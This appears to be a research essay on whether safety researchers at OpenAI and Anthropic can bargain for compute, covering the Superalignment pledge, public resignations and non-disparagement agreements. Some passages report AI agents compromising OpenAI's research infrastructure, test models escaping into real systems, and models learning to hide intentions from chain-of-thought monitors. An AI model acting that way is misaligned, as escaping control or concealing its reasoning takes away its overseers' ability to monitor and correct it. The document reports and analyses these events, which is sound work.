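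Shah's example is a good argument against committing to a particular method. It is a weaker argument against reserving a share of compute and letting researchers decide how to use it, since they can switch methods without losing the compute. Executives could still object that a guaranteed budget would keep funding poor projects. Some of this waste is hard to avoid, because a budget that executives can cut whenever they think a project is poor gives slow research very little protection.

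### Safety researchers with little leverage of their own

One reader told Dempsey that safety researchers had no leverage to lose, because AI companies may fund safety research only to keep their star capabilities researchers happy. If so, it matters little how scarce safety researchers are or whether AI can do their jobs. Their position would change only when AI replaced the capabilities stars, and safety research would need to have succeeded by then.

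On this bleaker view, support from capabilities researchers may keep a safety team in existence without giving it any say over its size or direction. If those researchers are content that a safety team exists and has some respected people in it, the company has no reason to provide more.

Safety researchers may also weaken their own position by being so willing to join AI companies. *It will cost you nothing to bribe a utilitarian* makes this argument as a joke economics paper, which ends by saying that the joke describes something real. A utilitarian judges an action only by its consequences. The title adapts a piece of folklore about cryptocurrencies whose largest coin holders control the network. If an attacker credibly commits to buying 51% of the coins, all the coins become worthless, so their owners will sell for any price above zero.

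In the paper's model, a company wants to hire enough safety-minded people to look responsible to the public and to governments. Each recruit wants the company to do more for safety in return. The company would agree only if the total cost of meeting these requests were no more than the reputation was worth. It can hire everyone it needs while doing almost nothing more for safety, because a utilitarian recruit compares what the company will do if the recruit joins with what it will do otherwise, and accepts any improvement, however small.

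Suppose, using invented numbers, that the company needs 20 safety researchers to gain a reputation worth $50 million a year. If each insisted on $2 million a year in extra compute for safety work, the company would spend $40 million and still come out ahead. If each accepted $10,000, it would pay only $200,000.

A utilitarian should count helping a reckless company look responsible as a bad consequence of joining it. But if 30 people are ready to take the 20 jobs, each can reasonably think that the company will get its reputation whether or not they join. A team whose members bargain one by one has the same weakness, but here the company can exploit it before the researchers have met. The researchers could solve this by agreeing that none of them would join for less than $2 million of compute.

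A reader objected that since there are several AI companies, they should bid against each other for safety researchers. The reply was that a steady supply of people willing to work for these companies would reduce what researchers could demand, however many companies there were. Both points can be true. Competition increases what researchers can demand only if at least two companies want the same people badly enough, and it helps experienced researchers more than beginners.

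Another comment on the joke paper separates two reasons for wanting safety researchers in AI companies. If the main benefit comes from the work they do, companies should have as many of them as possible, even if they demand nothing. If it comes from what the company gives up to hire them, researchers should restrict their supply, as a closed-shop union does by making employers hire only its members. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith seems to have the first kind of benefit in mind. In November 2025, Carlsmith explained in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* that the new job was to help design the character of Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Carlsmith thought, with some uncertainty, that this might be the most useful work available. It could improve how Claude behaves even if Anthropic conceded nothing to hire Carlsmith.

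The harshest critics think that safety staff do harm by making the companies look trustworthy. Governments may be less inclined to impose strict rules on a company that employs well-known safety researchers, and idealistic engineers may be more inclined to join it. This kind of reputation may also be worth money. thezvi thinks that OpenAI's claim to be the good guys may have been its main selling point when it recruited its first staff, and that it also made capital much cheaper to raise.

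If that is true, safety researchers should have leverage after all. They could threaten to damage the company's credibility by leaving together. Some critics believe that if all alignment researchers resigned in protest, politicians would finally ask what was wrong. A safety researcher at Google DeepMind has replied that the effect might be small. Many employees work on making current models follow instructions. Outsiders would call this work alignment, and most of the people doing it would not quit. The company could present them as its safety researchers and keep much of its credibility, even though it had lost its long-horizon research.

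Researchers may also be reluctant to use whatever leverage they have. One former OpenAI researcher recalls being afraid to do anything that might get them fired, even though they didn't much mind whether they stayed or left. The DeepMind researcher worries that public criticism would make senior managers see safety staff as troublemakers and stop listening to them. Both fears help a company avoid pressure from people who could easily find work elsewhere.

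After Coxon resigned, two safety research leads at Anthropic publicly agreed with parts of Coxon's warning. Nolan quotes Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science, as putting the chance that AI kills all humans within ten years at more than 10%. Hubinger added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and was not clearly on track to get one. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, wrote that the most senior employees were the most concerned, but companies kept building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible rivals.

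People who see researchers as an important check could take this as evidence that safety staff at Anthropic can speak freely. Pessimists could reply that the company had little to fear from their frankness. Anthropic was then preparing a stock listing that might value it at close to $2 trillion. Employing people who are so open about the danger may even benefit the company, since outsiders may conclude that it takes the danger seriously.

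Shah offers the best argument against the pessimists. Google DeepMind had a safety team long before Shah joined. Shah argues that the company did not have to spend money on one, so its leaders must care about safety to some degree. Shah told Wiblin that company safety teams are "probably the biggest force" in the technical work of making AI systems safe. If the teams disappeared, the companies would keep building models, with fewer people to fix the problems.

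Shah thinks outsiders should picture AI companies as apathetic rather than hostile. The makers of Gemini, Google's main AI model, have to satisfy perhaps a hundred requirements at once, from speed to the number of languages it supports, and a change that improves safety may unexpectedly make something else worse. So the company can make only a few safety changes at a time, and anyone who wants one has to specify exactly what to do and show that it won't interfere with the other requirements. On this account, safety researchers get results far more by being useful to busy colleagues than by threatening to leave.

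Shah runs one of these teams and has a natural interest in thinking that they matter. The claim that DeepMind didn't need one also assumes that the company gained nothing from it in recruitment or reputation, which the pessimists dispute. Still, the team has existed for years at a company whose founder said from the start that safety was part of the mission, so pressure from staff is not the only possible explanation for the team's existence.

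Shah's description is less encouraging for long-term research. Shah said the team's needs had shifted over the past year or two towards people who would get an obvious improvement into the product, rather than look for the ideal solution and write a paper about it. A safety team can therefore have a good deal of influence over current models while its slower research gets less attention. Pessimists could be right that safety staff can do little to protect research with no immediate use, even if they are wrong that safety staff don't matter.

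### The questions that divide them

The disagreement comes down to five questions that the record can help to answer:

- **Do companies keep the promises that researchers win?** If they usually do, it makes sense for candidates and employees to bargain for resources. If they don't, even a generous concession may be little more than a way to recruit people.
- **Do public resignations help the research left behind?** They may make executives more careful with the remaining team, or remove the people who were best able to defend it.
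- **Can collective pressure reach research budgets?** Staff have helped to stop objectionable projects, and more than 1,300 signed a letter in July 2026 calling for tools to slow automated AI development, but neither achievement gives a safety team more chips.
- **Does researchers' leverage survive growth?** Dempsey expects larger, publicly traded companies with more automated research to need individual researchers less, whereas Bahat expects the power of AI talent to grow with the technology.
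- **Do formal mechanisms last longer?** Researchers should spend their leverage on contracts, reserved budgets or board seats only if executives would find these harder to undo than an informal promise.

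## Whether companies keep the promises that bargaining wins

On 5 July 2023, OpenAI announced a new team, called Superalignment, that would try to work out within four years how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. The company promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date" in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023). Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist, would lead the team with Jan Leike, the head of alignment.

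The team's plan needed a great deal of compute. The team meant to build an AI system about as good at alignment research as a person, then use vast numbers of chips to have it do most of the remaining work. The researchers would search the system for bad behaviour to check that it was safe, and would deliberately train misaligned models to test whether their methods could catch them.

Altman first talked about endowing a prize. In several meetings in the spring of 2023, he dropped the idea and argued for an in-house team, according to an April 2026 New Yorker article quoted by thezvi. An endowment is hard to take back, but managers can cut an in-house team's compute at the next quarterly budget.

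It isn't clear that the researchers bargained for the 20%. OpenAI may have offered it before anyone threatened to leave. But Leike later told The New Yorker that the promise was "a pretty effective retention tool", so OpenAI did benefit from making it.

### What the team received

Four people who worked on or closely with the team told The New Yorker that it received 1% to 2% of OpenAI's compute. A researcher on the team said that most of this was "on the oldest cluster with the worst chips". The researchers believed that OpenAI was keeping its better hardware for work that made money, which OpenAI disputes.

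About six people had told Kahn a similar story in May 2024. They said executives routinely refused the team's requests for flex compute, although the team never came close to using 20%. Bob McGrew, vice-president of research, relayed the refusals, and Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, helped make the decisions. According to The New Yorker, when Leike complained to Murati, she told him to stop pressing the point because the commitment had never been realistic.

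Kahn's sources were anonymous, and some may also have spoken to The New Yorker, so the two reports may not be fully independent. But when Leike resigned, he said under his own name that the team had sometimes struggled for compute. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn, and the denial in The New Yorker was about where the better hardware went.

The team still did some work despite the shortage, including the December 2023 experiments on supervising a stronger model with a weaker one. But one of Kahn's sources said the team's more ambitious ideas suffered.

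### How much compute the pledge required

The same source said nobody gave the team a clear way to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% in each of the four years, or 5% a year, adding up to 20%. It could also have meant 1% or 2% a year for three years and the rest in the fourth.

Figures that OpenAI published later allow an estimate of what each reading would have meant. Companies often measure compute by the electrical power it uses. *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* (Friar, 2026) reports that OpenAI had 0.2 gigawatts (200 megawatts) in 2023, 0.6 in 2024 and about 1.9 in 2025. If the 2023 figure is roughly what the company had secured by that July, 20% of it would be about 40 megawatts.

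| Reading of the pledge | Compute per year | Share of OpenAI's 2023 total | Share of 2024 total | Share of 2025 total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% every year | 40 megawatts | 20% | 6.7% | 2.1% |
| 5% every year | 10 megawatts | 5% | 1.7% | 0.5% |
| 1–2% for three years, the rest in the fourth | 2–4 megawatts, then 28–34 | 1–2% | 0.3–0.7% | 0.1–0.2% |

The 1% to 2% that the team reportedly received would be 2 to 4 megawatts of the 2023 total, or 6 to 12 megawatts of the 2024 total. The team existed from July 2023 to May 2024, so the true amount was probably between 2 and 12 megawatts. Even 12 megawatts is less than a third of what the promise required under the most generous reading. It is slightly more than the promise required under the 5% reading, and under the last reading OpenAI had not broken its promise when it disbanded the team.

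This estimate probably favors OpenAI. Older chips do less computing per megawatt, and "secured" may have included chips the company had ordered but not yet received, which would raise all the amounts it owed.

OpenAI's promise covered only compute that it had already secured, but many people thought it had promised more. A few weeks after the announcement, the podcast 80,000 Hours introduced an interview with Leike by saying that OpenAI would give the project over 20% of its computational resources. The difference mattered because OpenAI was growing fast. By 2025, 40 megawatts was about 2% of its total.

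The pledge also shrank relative to OpenAI's computing budget. The New Yorker valued the promised compute at potentially more than $1 billion. Spread evenly over four years, $1 billion would be $250 million a year. Quartz (2026) reports that Brockman expected the company to spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, of which $250 million would be 0.5%. OpenAI could therefore save a lot by delivering the compute late, but the researchers needed it early because they had four years to solve the problem and could not start their larger experiments without it.

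### What happened when the team lost Sutskever

Sutskever was unusually well placed to argue for the team. Elon Musk, who helped recruit him, called him the "linchpin for OpenAI being successful", according to Fortune (2023). Sutskever later testified that he had turned down $6 million a year at Google to join OpenAI, ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026) reported. Executives therefore had reason to think that he could easily find another job and that a pay rise would not satisfy him if his team did not get enough chips.

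In November 2023, Sutskever voted with other board members to fire Altman, and personally gave him the news. After a staff revolt brought Altman back, Sutskever left the board. Fortune (2024) reported that the company was still "discussing how he can continue his work at OpenAI", but he never returned to work there. Kahn's sources said that Sutskever no longer had access to the team's research or a role in directing it, and that nobody else on the team had enough influence to win its arguments over compute.

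Five of Kahn's sources said the team's problems with compute got worse after November. Another said the team had been short of compute from the beginning, and both accounts can be true. Sutskever was in office for only about the team's first four months, long enough for one or two quarterly budgets, and even then the team got far less than 20%. His standing may have made executives refuse less often, but they still did not keep the promise.

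It is also hard to separate the effect of Sutskever's absence from other changes at the time. Rosie Campbell, who worked on another OpenAI safety team, testified in May 2026 in Musk's lawsuit against the company. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reports that she said OpenAI had become less focused on research and more on products, and that she had worried because the new board members lacked the safety experience of the old ones. The Superalignment team might have lost compute to products even if Sutskever had kept his influence.

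Sutskever formally left OpenAI on 14 May 2024. Leike resigned immediately afterwards, according to Fortune (2024), and the company disbanded the team and reassigned its roughly 25 remaining members. By then OpenAI had managed without Sutskever for six months, so it lost little more when he formally left. If he had still been running its research, the prospect of his leaving might have given the team some protection.

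OpenAI also disbanded Campbell's team, AGI Readiness, at the end of 2024. It let the team's members look for other jobs in the company, but Campbell found none that would let her focus on the work she wanted to do, and she left.

### OpenAI's account of what it had promised

Later in 2024, several senators asked OpenAI in a letter whether it would honour its commitment to use 20% of its computing resources for AI safety research (US Senate, 2024). NDTV reports that OpenAI said it would, and Altman wrote on social media that the company was committed to giving at least 20% to "safety efforts across the entire company".

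The original announcement partly supports Altman. In it, OpenAI called the Superalignment team its "chief basic research bet" but added that it expected many teams to contribute. So OpenAI could have kept its promise while giving some of the compute to other people working on the same problem.

But Altman's phrase "safety efforts" covers much more. The announcement had described the new team's research as additional to existing work on the safety of current models such as ChatGPT. If OpenAI counts that existing work towards the 20%, it can meet much of the commitment with money it would have spent anyway.

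Altman's post also failed to mention that the promise covered only compute OpenAI had already secured, as had the senators' question. Taken literally, the post promised 20% of a much larger total. In 2024 that share would have been 120 megawatts rather than 40. With so many versions in circulation, a researcher who thought OpenAI was breaking its promise would first have had to establish what the promise was.

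The original four years have not run out. Leike gave the deadline as mid-2027 in AXRP's *24* (2023), a podcast interview. OpenAI could still deliver the compute by then, although not to the team it recruited with the pledge.

A member of OpenAI's alignment team who posts as roon gave a more favourable account after The New Yorker published its article. roon described the team as one of OpenAI's largest and most "compute rich" research programmes, and said that when the company dissolves a team, the reason usually has more to do with people than with the work. The current team looks for deceptive behaviour in models and studies ways to supervise their reasoning. roon considers this much the same work that Superalignment did.

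This is plausible, given how much OpenAI has grown. In 2025, it could have given alignment research the full 40 megawatts by setting aside about one chip in fifty. But roon gave no figures. thezvi accepts that the work is worth doing but thinks most of it improves current and near-future models, in the hope that the methods will carry over to more powerful ones. By thezvi's standard, OpenAI could now spend a lot on alignment and still neglect the problem Superalignment was meant to solve. thezvi adds that the original team may have neglected it too.

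### Amodei's demands in the 2019 Microsoft deal

OpenAI's leaders had fallen out over a safety promise before. In 2019, when Microsoft was about to invest in OpenAI, Dario Amodei, who then worked there, gave Altman a ranked list of safety demands. The first demand was that OpenAI keep the "merge and assist" clause in its charter. Tech Brew explains that this clause required OpenAI to stop competing with a rival that came closer to building AGI safely, and to give that rival its resources.

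Altman agreed. But in June, as the deal was closing, Amodei discovered a new provision that let Microsoft block any merger. "Eighty per cent of the charter was just betrayed," he told The New Yorker. When Amodei confronted him, Altman denied that the provision existed. Amodei read it aloud and eventually got a colleague to confirm to Altman that it was there. Altman says he doesn't remember this. In 2020, Amodei left with his sister Daniela and other colleagues to found Anthropic.

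Much of this account comes from Amodei, who now runs one of OpenAI's main rivals and wrote in his notes that "the problem with OpenAI is Sam himself". He has obvious reasons to make Altman look bad. Still, his central claim is about the text of a contract, which a self-serving memory is less likely to distort than what someone meant.

Amodei was asking for a rule about what OpenAI would do in the future, so the episode is not direct evidence about research budgets. But as in the Superalignment case, OpenAI could go on saying that it stood by its commitment after the people who cared most about it thought it had been lost. The clause calling for a merger stayed in the charter, although Microsoft had gained the power to prevent one, and OpenAI never withdrew the 20% pledge.

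### Whether it paid OpenAI to keep its word

Keeping an informal promise is in a company's interest if c ≤ δB, where c is the promise's yearly cost, B is the yearly value of the researchers' cooperation, and δ discounts that value by one year. OpenAI's published figures allow a rough estimate of c for the Superalignment pledge.

Friar reports annualised revenue of $2 billion in 2023, or about $10 million for each megawatt of compute. If the chips would otherwise have earned that average, giving 40 megawatts to safety research would have cost OpenAI $400 million a year in revenue, and giving 10 megawatts, as on the 5% reading, would have cost $100 million.

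With δ at 0.9, OpenAI would keep the larger promise only if the team's cooperation was worth at least $444 million a year, or almost $18 million for each of its roughly 25 members. It would keep the smaller promise if that cooperation was worth $111 million a year, or about $4.4 million per member. The $4.4 million figure is close to what companies were paying standout researchers by early 2025. The $18 million figure is plausible only if OpenAI placed a very high value on its reputation or feared that many capabilities researchers would also leave.

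These figures are crude because revenue is not profit and many of OpenAI's chips do research that earns nothing right away, so the true cost may have been much lower. But Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, says that more compute in these years would have brought in customers and revenue faster. This helps explain why Murati would have thought the commitment unrealistic.

The vague timetable made the promise weaker still. The condition assumes that the researchers stop cooperating after one year without the compute. Suppose instead that they need n years to be sure that the company has broken its word. A company that never pays then receives B for n years before it loses their cooperation, and keeping the promise pays only if

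c ≤ δⁿB.

If B is $100 million and δ is 0.9, the company will keep a promise that costs up to $90 million a year. That limit falls to $73 million if the researchers need three years to detect a breach. If executives doubt that the relationship will last, so that δ is only 0.54, the same delay lowers the limit from $54 million to $16 million.

If the promise meant that most of the compute would come in the fourth year, the team could not have proved a breach for three years. It would also have had little bargaining power when the largest share was due, because OpenAI would already have had most of the team's work. Leike left after ten months, when the company could still claim that the compute was coming.

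If the pledge persuaded researchers to join or stay in 2023, OpenAI had already benefited before the first quarterly budget.

Amodei's case fits the condition less well. Microsoft's investment was a large and immediate gain, while Amodei and his colleagues left only the following year. An executive who cared mainly about closing the deal might have accepted the risk of losing them. In hindsight, their departure hurt OpenAI badly, since they built a company that now competes with it, and Altman may have underestimated that harm.

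Altman may also not have known that he was breaking a promise. If his denial was sincere, he had not noticed what Microsoft's provision did. The condition applies to an executive who weighs the consequences of breaking a promise, and a threat to leave has no effect on an executive who doesn't realise he has broken one. In that situation, Amodei's best protection was to read the contract before it was signed.

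### Resources that did arrive

OpenAI has given up something of value for safety research at least once. When it released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, in 2024, it hid the chain of thought from users. This is the text in which the model works through a problem before it answers. Pachocki (2026) explains in *An Alien Mind* that researchers wanted to read this text for signs of bad intentions. If users could see it, OpenAI would come under pressure to train the model to make its reasoning look acceptable, and the model might learn to hide those signs.

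Pachocki says that OpenAI has tried to follow this rule ever since, although monitoring is becoming less reliable as models get better at manipulating their own reasoning. The decision protected a research method for at least two years, which is more than the compute pledge achieved. But it also made the model harder for competitors to copy by training on its reasoning, which Pachocki calls a secondary motive. There is also no sign that researchers had to bargain for the decision. Pachocki helped lead the work on reasoning models and understood early why their reasoning was worth protecting.

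OpenAI has more recently used a large amount of compute for safety. In July 2026 it discovered that its own AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and in August it found early evidence that its next model, Astra, might have critical hacking abilities. According to *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI expanded its monitoring, which used roughly 20% as much compute as running the models being monitored. It also moved safety and alignment work into its new secure systems ahead of other projects.

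The two 20% figures match by coincidence. OpenAI did not say how much of its inference it monitors, but if it monitored 200 megawatts, about a tenth of its 2025 capacity, a 20% overhead would come to 40 megawatts, the same as the original pledge. If monitoring counts among Altman's "safety efforts across the entire company", OpenAI could fulfil its promise without giving any chips to research on future systems. OpenAI also allocated the compute because of a security breach, and no team seems to have negotiated for it.

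OpenAI has also announced a $7.5 million grant to The Alignment Project, a fund for independent researchers created by the UK's AI Security Institute. Once OpenAI has paid the grant, it can't reassign the money to a product team, a protection that the Superalignment researchers never had. But the grant is less than 1% of the $1 billion that the 2023 pledge might be worth by The New Yorker's estimate.

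None of these is a clear example of researchers bargaining for a particular resource and then receiving it, though such cases may be common. A team that gets the chips its managers promised has no reason to resign or talk to a journalist, so outsiders are much more likely to hear about broken promises. The AI company employee who had seen candidates win safety concessions may have seen some promises kept. Two bad cases at OpenAI, both involving Altman, can't show how often companies in general keep their promises.

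Better information would help, and OpenAI evidently has it. In September 2026, it published figures on how its chips moved between projects after it restricted work on Astra. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* reports that compute for Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in one week, and that other models took up about 85% of the freed compute. A company that tracks its chips this closely could also publish how many go to long-horizon safety research each quarter.

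## What public resignations do for the research left behind

When Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, he said publicly that his team had struggled for compute. A researcher who resigns this way gives up any say in the next budget and hopes that embarrassment will change how executives treat the colleagues who stay. Executives may become more careful for fear of another resignation. They may also find the next budget cut easier because the person most likely to object has gone.

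Six of the best-known departures from OpenAI and Anthropic between 2024 and 2026 concerned quite different kinds of work:

| Who left | Company and date | Work | Main complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | OpenAI, April 2024 | Governance research | OpenAI was not ready for AGI |
| Jan Leike | OpenAI, May 2024 | Alignment research | Products came before safety |
| Mrinank Sharma | Anthropic, February 2026 | Safeguards research | The world was in peril |
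| Zoë Hitzig | OpenAI, February 2026 | Economics and early safety policy | Advertising in ChatGPT |
| Jacob Coxon | Anthropic, September 2026 | Pretraining | Both companies were racing to superintelligence |
| David Robinson | OpenAI, October 2026 | Transparency | OpenAI took too little care between launches |

Only Leike ran a large programme of long-horizon safety research. Kokotajlo also worked on long-term questions, but in governance research, which needs few chips. Coxon was a capabilities researcher who worked on pretraining, the first and usually the largest stage of building a model. Leike's case is therefore the only one of the six that shows directly how a resignation affects a team that depends on compute.

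### How Leike's team dispersed

Before he resigned, Leike had tried to change OpenAI from the inside. He said he had disagreed with its leaders about priorities "for quite some time" before they reached a breaking point (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). He ended his posts by asking the remaining employees to change the company's culture.

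On the day Jan Leike posted his criticism of OpenAI, Bloomberg reported that the company had dissolved the Superalignment team and would fold it into its other research. His criticism came too late to save the team, and it almost certainly wasn't why OpenAI broke it up. Both of the team's leaders had just left, and executives chose not to appoint new ones and keep it going.

OpenAI put John Schulman, one of its co-founders, in charge of alignment research, but he left for Anthropic three months later. He said he wanted to concentrate on alignment, and that OpenAI's leaders had been committed to investing in it. His statement is evidence that they had not given up on alignment research, although people often speak kindly of an employer they are leaving.

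*Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) reports Kokotajlo's estimate that, of roughly 30 people who had worked on AGI safety at OpenAI, about 16 remained by August 2024. It names eight who had left besides Leike and Sutskever. Kokotajlo said the departures were not coordinated, and he thought people were "sort of individually giving up". This was probably the least effective way to use their bargaining power, because a company can rearrange its work after each of fourteen separate resignations but would struggle to do so if all fourteen people left together.

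Leike's resignation doesn't explain all of these losses. Kokotajlo left before him and dated the decisive change to November 2023, when three board members focused on AGI safety lost their seats. OpenAI's growing attention to products may have caused both Leike's resignation and the later ones. Some of the research survived because OpenAI let some of those who stayed work on similar projects in other teams.

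OpenAI announced a safety and security committee in May 2024 and appointed Zico Kolter, a professor who works on AI security, to its board in August. The criticism may have encouraged both decisions. But the committee's job was to make recommendations about the company's projects, and recommendations alone do not guarantee chips for a research team.

Researchers who resign publicly also can't threaten to resign over later decisions. Suppose cutting a safety team's compute would save a company $30 million, but four team members would each have an even chance of resigning publicly over it. If each public resignation does $20 million of damage, the expected cost is $40 million, so the company doesn't make the cut. Now suppose three of the four have already resigned over something else. The expected cost falls to $10 million, and the company makes the cut. The three resignations would protect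 the research only if they convinced executives that the next one would do more than $60 million of damage.

Kokotajlo's description of OpenAI fits the pessimistic half of this example. He told Goldman that people focused on AGI safety were being increasingly marginalised, and that what a company considers reasonable depends on what most of its employees think. Each time someone worried about the long term leaves, that worry becomes more unusual among those who remain. But Kokotajlo had left OpenAI four months before he said this, and presumably relied partly on friends who still worked there.

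### The exit agreements that Kokotajlo exposed

Kokotajlo achieved a clearer result on OpenAI's non-disparagement agreement. When he quit, the company asked departing employees to sign a promise never to criticise it or reveal that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or signed and later broke the agreement, could lose vested shares. Kelsey Piper of Vox obtained the terms and published them in May 2024.

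Kokotajlo refused to sign. He said that the shares he expected to lose made up about 85% of his family's net worth.

These terms raised the cost of speaking far more than the cost of leaving. A researcher might have $2 million in vested shares and another $1 million due to vest over the next year, and a rival might offer $800,000 in shares to replace the unvested ones. Signing and leaving quietly would cost the researcher $200,000, while leaving without signing would cost $2.2 million because the vested shares would be lost too.

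A non-disparagement agreement pushes people to leave silently, which Hirschman thought conveyed almost no information. It also makes a friendly farewell hard to interpret. When Sutskever left, he wrote that he was confident OpenAI would build safe and beneficial AGI. He may well have meant it, but outsiders had no good way to distinguish sincere praise from caution while OpenAI could take away its critics' shares.

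Within days of Piper's report, Altman said he was embarrassed and had not known about the threat to vested shares. OpenAI then told former employees that it had never cancelled anyone's vested shares and would not do so, whether or not they had signed. It also released them from their promise not to criticise the company, except where that promise was mutual.

Kokotajlo had several advantages. His complaint concerned a written document that a journalist could print, so OpenAI could not dispute what it had promised, though it could with the compute pledge. The change also cost OpenAI very little, whereas even the 5% reading of the compute pledge would have cost it about $100 million a year in revenue. The threat to vested shares probably alarmed capabilities researchers as much as safety researchers, since both groups were paid in the same shares.

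The new rules let former employees tell outsiders what was happening to safety research without risking their savings. This matters because whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report illegal conduct. But the rules did little for researchers still at OpenAI, who needed the company's permission and chips. Kokotajlo told Goldman in August that there was a "chilling effect" on people inside the company who wanted to publish research on the risks of AGI, and that communications and lobbying staff had gained influence over what was appropriate to publish.

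### Why giving up money makes a warning credible

Outsiders can rarely check a researcher's warning about unreleased models, but they can see what the researcher gave up to make it. Economists call such a sacrifice a costly signal. It works when only someone who believes the warning would accept the loss.

Suppose the publicity from a dramatic resignation is worth $200,000 in speaking fees and job offers. A researcher who only wants publicity will not give up $1 million to get it, but one who believes the company may cause a catastrophe might. Suppose also that an outsider starts with even odds that a critic is sincere, and thinks 60% of sincere critics would give up the money but only 10% of insincere ones would. If the critic gives it up, the outsider should then be about 86% confident that the critic is sincere.

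A researcher who gives up a fortune to criticize an employer can still be mistaken. But the sacrifice does rule out a common suspicion about people who warn about powerful AI, that they are advertising their employer's products.

Coxon answered that suspicion by telling Axios that he no longer had anything to gain from raising Anthropic's valuation (*Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*). Employees there had to stay for six months before any shares vested, and he left after four. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026), a technology blogger's account of the episode, cites a report that he joined in July, which would make his stay about two months, but his own account to Axios seems more reliable.

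Coxon gave up shares he was about to receive, though some commentators described them as already his. The timing still matters, because someone who mainly wanted attention could wait, collect the shares and then make the same speech. For example, if an employee's grant is worth $4 million over four years and the first $500,000 arrives after six months, an employee who resigns in the fourth month loses that $500,000 to speak two months earlier.

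The total value of unvested shares is a weaker measure of sacrifice, because the shares pay for work the employee has not yet done, and a rival may offer a similar amount for the same work. A researcher who changes employers therefore loses less than the shares' headline value. Coxon left the industry, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic boss calls for slowing pace of AI development* (2026), so no rival replaced his unvested shares.

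He still owns shares in OpenAI, so he could gain from damaging its main competitor. But he accused both companies of recklessness and suggested that a temporary ban on improving AI might be necessary. A ban would presumably hurt OpenAI's shares too.

Scientific standing, as well as money given up, can make a departing researcher's warning credible. Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped found the field, left Google in May 2023 so that he could speak freely about the dangers of AI, and people listened because of his standing. Researchers in their twenties have little such standing, so a visible sacrifice adds more to their credibility. Vesting schedules and non-disparagement agreements increase that sacrifice, which makes public warnings more convincing but also rarer.

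### A hundred million views and few changes

Barrett (2026) reported in *AI safety shake-up* that researchers publicly left both OpenAI and Anthropic in one week of February 2026. Sharma had led Anthropic's research on safeguards, which protect current models from misuse. Hitzig, an economist who left OpenAI, objected in a New York Times essay to advertising in ChatGPT, where users had confided details of their private lives. Neither was asking for more compute for long-horizon research, so we can learn little from their departures about whether a resignation can win it.

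Coxon drew far more attention. He almost certainly published his posts on Tuesday 8 September, though sources differ. Nolan, writing on Wednesday 9 September, dated them to Monday. Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*, says Tuesday, and Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, gives 8 September. paddo adds that it was evening on the US west coast, when it was already the 9th in Europe.

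According to paddo, the first of Coxon's seven posts had 169 million views by 13 September. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, puts Leike's post at 6.1 million views and Sharma's at roughly 1 million. Coxon's post therefore had about 28 times as many views as Leike's, although one person may account for several views.

Coxon's message was hardly new. Lichtenberg counts at least four earlier resignations or mass statements since 2023, several by more senior people. This time, safety researchers still at Anthropic publicly agreed with Coxon. The public mood was also different. Lichtenberg points to growing anger about data centres, which local opposition blocked or delayed in at least 75 places in the first three months of 2026.

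Lichtenberg also describes an availability cascade, in which people find a claim more plausible because they keep hearing it, and so repeat it to others. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so the size of Coxon's audience is poor evidence that he was more credible than Sharma or Hinton. Cascades also mean a researcher planning to resign can't predict the effect, since much the same words might reach a million people in February and a hundred million in September.

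Politicians responded quickly. Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell", and a former British Treasury minister called for an international treaty on superintelligence. Senator Bernie Sanders was already working on a bill to pause AI development. These responses were about how fast companies should build AI, and none required a company to give safety researchers more chips.

Forlini thinks Coxon would have achieved more by being specific. Coxon named no project that a company should stop, released no emails or messages, and proposed no particular law. Forlini quotes a journalist who said Coxon was not really blowing the whistle, because he had revealed nothing secret about either company. Kokotajlo's success supports Forlini's criticism. He had a much smaller audience than Coxon, but he could point to a contract term that OpenAI could remove.

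Coxon may have had nothing comparable to reveal. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with its competitors. He feared that the pressure to race would eventually make companies cut corners. He could not have supported that prediction with an incriminating document, and Anthropic could not have removed the pressure alone. Forlini also sees an advantage in Coxon's vagueness, since other researchers may find it easier to speak if nobody expects them to bring proof.

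Dario Amodei published an essay on 12 September calling on AI companies to slow down, and Altman supported a voluntary slowdown. The next day, Amodei told CNN that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. paddo concluded that Amodei's agreement "cost nothing and changed nothing", and found that he and Coxon agreed about the danger but not the remedy. Coxon had raised the possibility of a ban on improving models, while Amodei wrote that a slower pace did not mean halting training or technical progress.

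That verdict came only five days after the resignation. In November, Anthropic did give something up when it delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model* (2026). Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei presented the announcement as a sequel to his September essay.

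A delay could help long-horizon research by giving researchers more time to prepare for future models. But six weeks is only about 4% of a three-year project, and the gain may disappear if a competitor releases an equally powerful model in the meantime. Anthropic's stated purpose for the delay was to improve its security, and that work may occupy some of the same people.

### Resignations or security incidents

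AI companies slowed down several times in 2026, and it would be easy to credit the resignations. The order of events makes that difficult:

- In July, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that models under test had escaped and entered real computer systems. Both companies paused some evaluations, Huamani reports.
- On 18 August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause of some of its reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and error.
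- On 28 August, OpenAI began training a model significantly more powerful than Astra, its best public model, according to Nolan.
- On 8 September, Coxon resigned.
- From 20 September to 1 October, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models. It explained in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that a research model had gained limited internet access.
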